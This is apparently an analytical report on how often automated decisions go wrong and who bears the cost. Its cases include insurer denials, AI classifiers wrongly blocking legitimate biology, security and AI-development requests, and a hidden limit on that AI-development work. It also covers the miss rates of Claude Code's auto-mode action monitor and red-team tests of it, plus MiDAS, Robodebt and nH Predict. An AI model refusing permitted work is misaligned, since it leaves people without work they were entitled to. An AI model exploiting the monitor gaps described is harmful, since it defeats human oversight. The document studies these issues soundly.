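| 13% | 71% | 2.6% |
| 30% | 31% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 19% | 4.4% |
| 80.7% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

In the first row, patients and doctors are very good at recognising a mistake and nearly always act on it. In the last row, whether they appeal is unrelated to the merits of the case.

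A random sample of denials avoids this problem because it includes people who never appealed. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2022) used a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed the cases, with doctors reviewing some of them, and the report estimated that 13% of denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. With 250 cases, the margin of error is several points either way.

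In 2018, insurers denied about 1.5 million prior authorization requests and reversed 86,193 of those denials on appeal, just under 6%. If about 13% of denials were wrongful that year too, appeals corrected fewer than half of them, even assuming every reversal was deserved.

The 13% error rate is harder to reconcile with the 2024 figures. If it still held, 71% of wrongly denied people must have appealed, which seems far too many, since Mello and colleagues found that patients struggle to understand the letters. Insurers may have been making more mistakes by 2024. Or many of the reversed denials may have been reasonable given the documents the insurer had at the time, and the 2022 reviewers might not have counted those as errors. Another random sample would help to test these explanations.

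Appeal rates vary so much that overturn rates are a poor basis for comparing services or insurers. Members of CVS plans appealed 19.9% of denials in 2024, while members of Kaiser plans appealed 1.6%. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, people appealed 19.6% of ambulance transport denials in 2022 and won 26.3% of those appeals. They appealed 1.5% of medical equipment denials and won 63.9%. Appeals therefore reversed about 5% of all ambulance denials and about 1% of all equipment denials, even though the overturn rate was much higher for equipment.

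The same pattern appears in KFF's comparison of the inspector general's results for the three kinds of care after a hospital stay. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials reversed, as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
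| Skilled nursing | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Skilled nursing decisions had by far the highest overturn rate of the three groups. But insurers reversed nearly as large a share of all denials in the other two groups, where they refused more than half of the requests.

### Why insurers give way on appeal

Insurers say many reversals don't mean the original denial was improper. According to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, the insurers' trade association, AHIP, complained that the inspector general's reports disregarded missing documents and other administrative reasons for denial, and ignored well-known problems with the cost and quality of post-acute care.

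Missing documents probably explain some of the reversals. Longer checks wouldn't catch those errors, though a phone call to the doctor might. But in the 2022 sample, insurers sometimes said a request lacked documents when the reviewers found enough in the file to support it. Insurers don't have to report why they reversed a decision, so outsiders can't tell how common either situation is.

An insurer may also have tactical reasons to concede. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and KFF notes that losing there hurts the plan's star rating, a public quality score. If few people appeal, giving in to those who do can be cheaper than risking the rating. The 2025 figures are consistent with this. Insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes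 and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Neither Medicaid nor marketplace plans automatically send upheld denials to outside review. The programmes also differ in patients and services, so the outside review may be only part of the reason.

A tactical reversal is weaker evidence that the patient was entitled to care, but it supports the cost-shifting argument. An insurer that denies freely and concedes on appeal pays for the care of the few who object and avoids paying for everyone else's. An insurer that never checks its unappealed denials would get the same result without intending to.

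### AI errors and human errors

These records almost never show whether an AI or a person made a mistake. In the sample published in 2022, some insurers wrongly denied care by applying clinical rules that Medicare doesn't have, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others overlooked documents. Of the payment denials for care already provided, 18% were wrong, mostly because a person missed something during manual review or because the software had not been correctly programmed or updated. The sample dates from 2019 and doesn't include what any AI had recommended.

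In a July letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote that the insurer's denial rate for skilled nursing had more than doubled in the two years after its parent company bought naviHealth, whose algorithm is the subject of lawsuits. A change of owner can bring new software, staff, targets and rules all at once, and the overall rate doesn't show which of them mattered.

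Insurers answer that people make every final denial. The subcommittee's earlier investigation had found signs that employees may have been under pressure to follow the machine's recommendation, in which case a person's signature is weak evidence of who decided. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter, an executive at Ensemble Health Partners, said that software decides which requests get automatic approval and which go to a clinician. Her company handles billing for hospitals and doctors, so she has an interest in the argument, but the example agency sorts its cases the same way. A person who reviews only the cases that software has marked as doubtful has a hint about the answer before reading them.

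To tell whether the software or the reviewer made an error, an outsider would need a random sample of requests, with the software's recommendation, the reviewer's decision and an independent judgement for each. A bill before Congress would require insurers to report what share of their decisions they made with the help of AI or similar technology. That share would not show how often reviewers disagree with the AI.

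Reviewers' workload is just as hard to determine. Insurers report a median response time of about one day for standard requests, but this measures how long patients wait, not how long reviewers spend on each file. The senators asked UnitedHealthcare how many employees and contractors evaluate requests for care after a hospital stay, and how many of them are doctors. Without such numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the company's reviewers have time to check requests properly.

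A 10-minute check of each of the 4.1 million denials in 2024 would have taken roughly 683,000 hours, or a year's work for some 380 full-time people. At $5 a minute, which is closer to the cost of a doctor's time than the example agency's $1, the checks would have cost about $205 million, or $6 a year for each of the 33 million members. Ten minutes may be too short for a complicated hospital file, but checks three times as long would still have cost under $20 per member.

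### Software merged without review

Software companies keep more detailed records of reviews than insurers publish. Programmers submit a change as a pull request, and a colleague normally reads it before it joins the main code. The software they use logs who reviewed the change and when.

Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) draws on such logs from 22,000 developers in about 4,000 teams over two years. It compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI coding tool use with its two quarters of highest use. In the high-AI quarters, 31.3% more pull requests went through without review by a person or an AI. The median time a pull request spent in review rose 441.5%, and the typical change was 51.3% larger. Production failures per pull request more than tripled.

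All this fits the capacity condition, with more output to check and no more time to check it. Osmani (2026), a software engineer, writes in the essay *Agentic Code Review* that nobody decided to stop reviewing, and that unread code became normal because reviewers couldn't keep up. The increase came even though AI tools were reviewing a quarter of all pull requests.

Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams, and Osmani warns readers to keep that in mind. A team's heaviest use of AI will usually fall in its most recent quarters, so the comparison mixes the effect of AI with anything else that changed over the two years, such as layoffs or tighter deadlines. Faros also reported only the measures that had a statistically significant relationship with AI use, which tends to make the overall effect look larger.

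The 31.3% increase in unreviewed changes is relative, so it could mean a rise from 10 in every 100 changes to 13. Developers also merged 16.2% more pull requests each, so if the 31.3% is a count per developer, the share that nobody reviewed rose by only about 13%.

Software teams let more code through unread even though they, unlike insurers, usually have to repair the faults themselves and hear about failures quickly.

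## What AI companies and online platforms report about their own errors

When someone sends a request to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, automated systems called classifiers check it for signs of misuse. If a classifier flags the request, a weaker model answers it or the user gets no answer. Nobody reads the request before this happens, because the user is waiting for a reply. Anthropic supplies and runs the system, and most of the figures on how often it is wrong come from Anthropic. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the large online platforms also supply and run their own systems, and most of the figures on those systems' errors come from the companies themselves.

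### Requests that go to a weaker model

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model for the general public. When a classifier linked a request to hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes requests the classifiers were right to stop. The share of sessions with a wrongly redirected request was therefore lower, by an unknown amount.

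Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which the company sets its classifiers to flag even requests it knows are probably harmless, so only requests that look clearly safe get through. A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through, and people who find a small gap in the classifier usually reach only harmless material. Anthropic set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. At the end of June, it added a classifier that blocks one known way around the safeguards in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the new classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding, but gave no figure.

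Anthropic set its widest safety margin in biology, where it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all queries blocked, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Helpful and dangerous biology requests can look alike. Making a live vaccine, for example, means growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic judged that misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. People with questions about symptoms or lab results could still use Opus 4.8, so they were no worse off than under a delay, but they did not benefit from the launch as other users did.

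Anthropic has since loosened the safeguards three times. The September figures come from Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* and the November ones from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

| 2026 | Change that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| August, Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology requests sent to a weaker model |
| September, Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool |
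| November, Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 (cybersecurity down 60%, biology down 40%) |

If each row measured the same thing, cybersecurity blocks would now be at 16% of their earlier level and biology blocks at 9%. Without a starting level, these percentages don't show how many people are still blocked.

Fewer blocks also don't necessarily mean a more accurate classifier. Part of the September fall happened because Anthropic changed its rules to let Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities. The same announcement gives the 60% both as a fall in false positives and as a fall in all interventions. Both can be true only if correct blocks also fell by about 60%, or if nearly all the blocks had been mistakes.

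Fable 5 also launched with a limit, hidden from users, that made the model less useful for some work on developing AI. Fortune (2026) reported that it affected about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic withdrew it within days after an outcry from researchers. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the company explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. Anthropic called its choice of a hidden limit "the wrong tradeoff". A hidden limit also reduces complaints, since people can't report a wrongful denial they don't know about.

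### What a blocked user has to do

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says that after a classifier triggers a block in Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, users see a notice that the model has changed, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until they switch back. Switching back may trigger the same classifier again, because the original request is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text that the user never wrote can cause a block. Users can report a mistake through a feedback button.

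Anthropic also charges for a request blocked before any answer appears if the classifier that blocked it covers biology, AI development or copying the model's abilities. The company says this makes organised attacks on its safeguards more expensive, and that its false positive rates are lowest in these categories. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same point. A biologist whose harmless request is blocked therefore pays for Anthropic's mistake, though the sum is small.

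OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warns that the company's automated systems may mistake legitimate security work for misuse and send the requests to an older model, GPT-5.2. Professionals can apply to have some safeguards lifted. Anthropic runs verification programmes for security work and the life sciences, and OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI says trusted access depends on the applicant's identity, and its Daybreak programme requires a physical security key. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that one Daybreak tier removes the additional screening and a stricter tier gives access to a model that refuses less.

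Verification lets the companies keep a wide safety margin for unverified users, but it also makes the people they wrongly block prove that they are harmless. This favours a security firm with staff to handle the application over a student or an unpaid volunteer who maintains free software.

### From a small rate to a number of people

If an AI service receives 100 million requests a day and wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, it makes 100,000 wrongful blocks a day. Fable 5's hidden limit affected 0.03% of traffic, which would be 30,000 requests a day on a service of that size.

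Most of the blocks would also be mistakes. If 10,000 of the 100 million requests were harmful and the classifiers caught 9,000 of them, only about one block in 12 would be correct. An operator could still think this worthwhile if the harm were serious enough, but the 0.1% figure alone doesn't show what share of blocks are mistakes.

A rate per request also doesn't show who gets blocked. If ten million people each sent ten requests a day and 100,000 of those requests were blocked at random, each person would be blocked about once every 100 days. If the same number of blocks all fell on 20,000 security and biology researchers, each would be blocked five times a day. The rate would be 0.1% in both cases, but in the second the researchers would probably stop using the service for their work.

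Blocks seem to cluster in certain kinds of work. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that on the FrontierBench benchmark, Anthropic's older classifiers triggered 42% of the time, those for Opus 5 triggered 5% of the time, and those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* that many people who defend computer systems were getting high refusal rates from several companies' models.

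Anthropic's early figure of under 5% is a rate per session, so a session with 30 blocks counts the same as a session with one.

### Adults whom ChatGPT takes for teenagers

In January 2026 OpenAI began using a model to predict which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18. OpenAI says the prediction is based on how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the age they gave. Accounts predicted to belong to minors get extra protections that limit exposure to inappropriate content.

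An adult whom the model misjudges as a minor has to prove their age to Persona, an identity-verification company, usually with a selfie and sometimes with an official document. In Italy, Persona may ask for both. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. If the check doesn't confirm that they are an adult, the restrictions may stay.

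OpenAI describes the correction process as fast and simple, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many users objected to handing over more personal information to correct a mistake they hadn't made. YouTube had already introduced a similar system, which Android Authority (2026) says wrongly flagged "countless" adults.

OpenAI accepts these errors partly because using the system shows which signals improve its accuracy. Adults it misjudges early on therefore have to send a selfie or use a restricted account so that later predictions can be better. OpenAI also learns about only some of its errors. If the model misjudged 1% of 100 million adults and 300,000 of these million people sent a selfie, OpenAI would discover 300,000 errors. The other 700,000 adults would look just like teenagers whom the model had classified correctly.

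### Banned accounts

Anthropic tells people who lose their Claude account to log in with it and fill out an appeal form, which its Safeguards team can investigate. On the same page, Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than normal. No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost accounts, says public attention sometimes makes a company review a case again, while ordinary users have only "a form and silence".

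Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the number of bans and appeals for the first half of 2026. The table also includes figures for late 2024, from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), and for late 2025. No AI Lockout restates the late 2025 appeals and reversals.

| | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.1 million | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
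| Appeals | 36,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,500 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned, as a share of appeals | 4.2% | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned, as a share of all bans | 0.14% | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals rose about 25-fold. The figures don't show whether Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more accounts or became more willing to reverse a ban. Because replies are slow, some reversals in one period may also be of bans from the previous period.

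The two most recent columns are the easiest to compare because Anthropic described bans the same way in both. Its 2024 page mentions only Usage Policy violations, while the later pages add terms of service breaches and use from unsupported countries.

None of these percentages measures the share of bans that were wrong, because only people who appealed could win. They also can't be usefully compared with the 80.7% of appealed denials that the health insurers reversed in 2024. A patient whose insurer refuses treatment is a real person with a doctor's request, whereas many banned accounts may belong to nobody who would appeal, such as the networks of thousands of fake accounts that Anthropic says its competitors use to copy its models. Banning a large batch of fake accounts lowers reversals as a share of bans, even if Anthropic treats its real customers no better than before.

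There are too many bans for people to check each one in advance. Spending ten minutes on each of the 11.4 million would have taken about 2,100 people working full time for the half-year, while ten minutes on each appeal would have taken about 74 people. Anthropic's page doesn't include the number of people who review bans or appeals, or how long they spend on each.

### Approval prompts in coding agents

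Coding agents are AI systems that write and run software for a person. Until this August, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve commands before running them. The user both operates the agent and reviews its commands, and often suffers if a command deletes the wrong files. Colleagues and customers can suffer too.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is better evidence that they read some of what they are asked to approve. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

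In auto mode, a classifier, rather than a person, reviews Claude's commands. It receives the user's messages and the commands but not Claude's explanations, which a human reviewer usually sees, so Claude can't use them to get a bad command approved. A quick first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders those cases.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
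|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

If ten in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the slower stage would spare the user about 810 needless blocks per 10,000 actions but let through one more dangerous action. Anthropic accepts the additional misses in exchange for far fewer false alarms. When an action is wrongly blocked, Claude normally just looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

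The 17% comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Someone who asks Claude to clean up a set of changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Low error rates per action also add up over a long session. At 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block, and a session with 100 has a 33% chance. The payroll company Gusto, which uses auto mode, sees at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, and some of those blocks are presumably correct.

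Before changing the default, Anthropic compared the classifier with 1,053 paid professional testers. Each tester worked on a coding task, and Anthropic replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier stopped 937, or 89%. In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester approved, and in six the tester stopped a command that the classifier allowed. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that repetition reduces attention, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

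As in other experiments on checking AI output, the testers had nothing of their own at stake, but they knew somebody was evaluating them.

Anthropic also had an AI model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are percentages of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so they show which mode is safer only if the safety systems flag both modes in the same way. People who choose auto mode may also give Claude different work.

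Anthropic's own tests of the classifier and those by outsiders have produced very different results.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions by Anthropic employees' agents | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Invented attempts to leak data, by Anthropic | 5.7% of 1,000 | not given |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 11% of 1,053 | not given |
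| Attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after fixes | 7% | not given |
| Researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich | 81% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |

The last row comes from BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which describes a benchmark of 128 scenarios such as cancelling a job or deleting old branches of code. The scenarios varied in how precisely the user had stated the request, so many depended on what the user had authorised, which is where the classifier is weakest. Auto mode also lets Claude edit files inside a project without asking the classifier, and a test of the whole system can count those edits as misses, which may also help explain the result. A version of Claude did the first round of labelling for the benchmark, and people checked its work.

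Anthropic's 17% also depends on where the test cases came from. The 52 dangerous actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set leaves out dangerous actions that everyone overlooked, which a classifier may also be more likely to miss.

Anthropic made the change partly to increase throughput. Teams and businesses that adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, and *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions. Anthropic doesn't claim that the classifier is as good as a careful person. It told users who check every command closely that auto mode is "arguably a regression", and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

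### Moderation reports in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services that moderate content to regularly publish indicators of how accurate their automated tools are and how often those tools may be wrong. This gives regulators an error rate for the tools themselves, which American insurers don't have to publish. Platforms must also report the disputes that users take to certified outside bodies and how those disputes ended.

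Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) is an overview of May to December 2025 that covers only some features of the Claude website. The company says that the official templates don't always suit a service like Claude. The report describes classifiers that run during conversations, and web addresses that Anthropic has its search provider block. The overview contains no error rates, and the figures go into separate templates. Owners of websites blocked by mistake may be the hardest affected people to count, because they may not use Claude and may never learn of the decision.

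Even when platforms publish error rates, the figures need careful reading. Suppose a platform's software removes a million posts, users appeal 50,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 20,000 posts. The platform can report an error rate of 2% (restored posts as a share of removals) or an overturn rate of 40% (restored posts as a share of appeals). If it also has people recheck a random sample of removals, it might find that 8% were wrong. As with the insurers' denials, only the sample includes wrong removals that users never appealed. An outside dispute body might reverse the platform's decision in half of the 500 cases it receives, but those are cases that users cared enough about to pursue twice.

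The share of removals that software makes on its own is easier to compare between platforms, but it measures how much work people do, not the software's accuracy. A platform that removes mostly spam can automate nearly everything and make few mistakes, while one that moderates political arguments may make many mistakes even with a large staff of reviewers. The safest comparison is between two periods on one platform, with the same rules and definition of an error.

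Some automated decisions have much worse consequences than the removal of a post. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of suspected child sexual abuse to the American clearinghouse. Software matched 12,614 of them to known images, which leaves little room for judgement, while a classifier identified 2,018 as new material. Anthropic's page gives no figure for reports that turned out to be mistaken. A mistaken report could expose an innocent person to a police investigation, and failing to report real abuse could leave a child in danger.

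### Whose definition of an error

An operator's false positive rate depends on its own rules about what it should block. Fable 5 still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, because Anthropic considers them usable for both good and harm. To a vaccine researcher whose question is redirected, this is a wrongful denial, but the classifier has worked as intended, so the case doesn't count as a false positive. In September Anthropic described its 85% improvement as a fall in wrong flags on elementary biology and medical questions, so the figure doesn't cover professional research.

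Independent tests could use a different definition, but Claude Fable 5's safeguards interfere with them. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some testers also withheld prompts because Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days.

People who leave are missing from all of these figures. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) came out as Anthropic announced its September improvements. In it, Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. A security researcher who switches to a rival after a week of wrongful blocks does not file an appeal or press a feedback button. Anthropic's block rate then falls without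 any change to the classifier, because the requests that would have set it off go elsewhere.

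## Case histories of errors that reached people

A company's own error figures usually count only the people who complained. For some mistakes, lawsuits and public inquiries show who lost money or care and who eventually compensated them. They also produce figures that favor one side, so it matters whether a court or an official review has confirmed a figure or a plaintiff has only alleged it.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

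After the 2008 recession, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. The state auditor also found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the agency hired technology companies to build MiDAS, an automated system meant to save money and catch fraud. MiDAS decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether past recipients had committed fraud. Anyone it accused had to repay the benefits with penalties and interest, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

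Government Technology, a trade publication, reports that MiDAS ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015 and decided cases going back as far as 2007. The only check in those cases was the accused person's reply, and some people never had a real chance to give one. The agency sent its messages to an online account that Teddy Broe, who later sued, had stopped using when his benefits ended, so he missed a demand for money that grew to more than $8,000. He appealed in April 2015. The agency took his tax refunds in May, rejected the appeal as too late, and changed its mind in November. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency's 2014 notices so poor that people couldn't appeal in time.

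People who replied on time could still lose money. *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (Michigan Supreme Court, 2022) describes how Grant Bauserman received two notices in December 2014 and a demand for $19,910. He protested before the deadline. A hearings office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund the following June. At the end of September, almost ten months after the notices and three weeks after Bauserman had filed a class action, the agency accepted that he had been entitled to the benefits and then returned his money.

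The published error counts measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 53,633 | Fraud cases that MiDAS flagged from late 2013 to mid-2015 |
| 93% | Share that were wrong among the cases the state had reviewed by December 2016 |
| 92% | Share of appeals in which the fraud finding failed |
| About 20,000 | People the agency admits it falsely accused with no human involvement |
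| About 28,000 | Other fraud findings, with some human involvement and a lower but still significant error rate |
| About 40,000 | Carr's total for people wrongly accused |

The 93% figure, from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), covers only some of the 53,633 cases. Carr's total would be about three-quarters of the 53,633 if each person had one case. The 92% figure covers only appeals but almost matches the state's own review, probably because so many accusations were wrong that it hardly mattered which ones people appealed.

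People were involved in 28,000 of the findings, and some of those were still wrong. Government Technology doesn't describe what the staff did or how long they spent. The cases they handled may also have differed from the fully automatic ones, so the lower error rate doesn't show how much their work helped.

At an error rate of 93%, checks would have been worthwhile even for an operator with very little at stake. If reviewers cost $1 a minute and take six minutes on average to find an error, as in the example agency, checking saves the operator money when each error that gets through costs it more than about $6.45. But the Michigan agency gained money from a false accusation unless the accused person got it overturned.

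Carr reports that the accused lost wages and cars, lost homes to foreclosure, and became unable to get a mortgage or sign a lease. Some went bankrupt. When lawyers began to challenge the accusations, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence to support them. In autumn 2015 the agency said that employees would start double-checking the system's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

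The state reimbursed people for lost benefits, and many spent that money on legal fees from their appeals. Compensation for the other harm took much longer. In July 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the victims could sue for damages. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, an average of about $6,700 each before any legal costs. The settlement came more than ten years after MiDAS began running without human backup, and it covered less than a tenth of Carr's 40,000. One of the original three plaintiffs had already lost his claim because he sued more than six months after the agency took his money.

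### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019 and used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. The Department of Human Services took a person's income from tax records, divided it evenly over a period, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight while on benefits. Beach (2026) calls this method income averaging in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment that approved the latest settlement.

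Suppose a cleaner earned $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. The tax record shows $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. The system would conclude that the cleaner had hidden $1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits. (All amounts in this case are in Australian dollars.)

The department then asked the person to explain the difference. If the explanation was missing or insufficient, the department declared a debt and collected it from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. This left the checking to the person accused. As long as staff had to apply the same averaging rule, giving them more time per file would have caught few of the errors, because the rule was wrong.

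According to Beach's judgment, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly $2,000 each. Some of these people did owe money. One category in the settlement covers people whose debt, once properly recalculated, was at least as large as the amount the government had collected. The 433,000 figure counts people who faced unlawful claims and is a weaker guide to how many had been paid correctly.

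The government expected a package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in late 2014 that income averaging might not comply with the law. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, found that the proposal put to Cabinet avoided the legal problem by leaving out averaging and falsely stating that the way of assessing income wouldn't change.

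People who appealed to an administrative tribunal won many rulings against income averaging, but the government kept using it. It ended the scheme in November 2019, the same month victims filed a class action.

The first settlement, in 2021, was for about $112 million. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes it as interest for certain group members, with legal costs included. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. These supported a claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two victims sought to reopen the settlement, and in June 2026 the court approved a new one of up to $548.5 million on top of the first.

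Of that sum, $475 million is for compensation, up to $60 million for running the payment process and up to $13.5 million for legal costs. A company that funded the litigation receives $35 million of the compensation. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the average payment can't be much more than $3,500. People whose money the government wrongly collected can take $1,750 without providing evidence, or ask for an individual assessment that may give them more. Relatives can claim for psychiatric illness if a Robodebt contributed to a death. The last payments are due by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

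The New Daily also reports that Robodebt cost the government more than $2.4 billion. Adding the $1.763 billion in unlawful debts to the two settlements gives $2.42 billion, so the figure probably includes about $1 billion that the government claimed but never collected. The government's actual loss is closer to the $660 million in settlements, plus whatever it spent to run, defend and wind up the scheme.

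### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

In November 2023, the families of two patients sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, software from its subsidiary naviHealth. The plaintiffs say the software compares a patient with a database of six million others and predicts how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital. They accuse the insurer of ending payment on the predicted date regardless of what the patient's doctors advise.

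Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in a fall. *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023) reports that UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his nursing facility in July 2022. His family appealed several times, lost, and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died almost a year later. Another patient, Dale Tetzloff, had a stroke at 74. The insurer stopped paying after 20 days, resumed after his wife won an appeal, and stopped again after 40 days. His care cost more than $70,000 over ten months.

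Three numbers from the lawsuit have been widely repeated. The plaintiffs stated them in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), and UnitedHealth responded to each in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

| Allegation | The plaintiffs' basis | UnitedHealth's answer | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff had to keep nursing stays within 1% of the days predicted | Reporting by the news site STAT | Denies it | The court has ordered the company to hand over staff evaluation and pay records |
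| More than 90% of denials are reversed, called a "90% error rate" | "Information and belief" | Denies it, and says the figure seems to describe the whole market | In June 2024, it reversed 99.7% of appealed denials of nursing-facility requests |
| Only about 0.2% of patients appeal | A KFF study of a different kind of insurance, sold to individuals on public marketplaces | Denies it | In Medicare Advantage, 11.5% of all denials in 2024 and 18% of nursing-facility denials in June 2024 |

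The 0.2% appeal rate is almost certainly too low for these patients. The 90% reversal rate may also be too low for some requests, but a reversal rate isn't an error rate. Lokken's own appeals failed, so his case isn't an example of denials being reversed on appeal.

The alleged 1% target makes sense only as an average over many patients, because 1% of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. A coordinator who allowed one person to stay longer would therefore have to send others home earlier. If the plaintiffs prove that such a target existed, reviewers had little freedom to disagree with the software even when they had time to read the file.

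UnitedHealth says the software doesn't make coverage decisions. In a statement that Payerchin quotes, the company called the software a guide to what help a patient may need in the facility and at home, and said UnitedHealth bases coverage on Medicare's rules and the patient's plan. It has also told the court that naviHealth doesn't use the software for rehabilitation or long-term care hospitals. Insurers as a group refuse more than half of requests for those hospitals, so high denial rates can arise without the software.

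The court has not decided who is right. It dismissed most of the claims and kept two. Both rest on the insurer's promise, in its plan documents, that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The main question is therefore whether people did so, rather than whether each denial was medically right.

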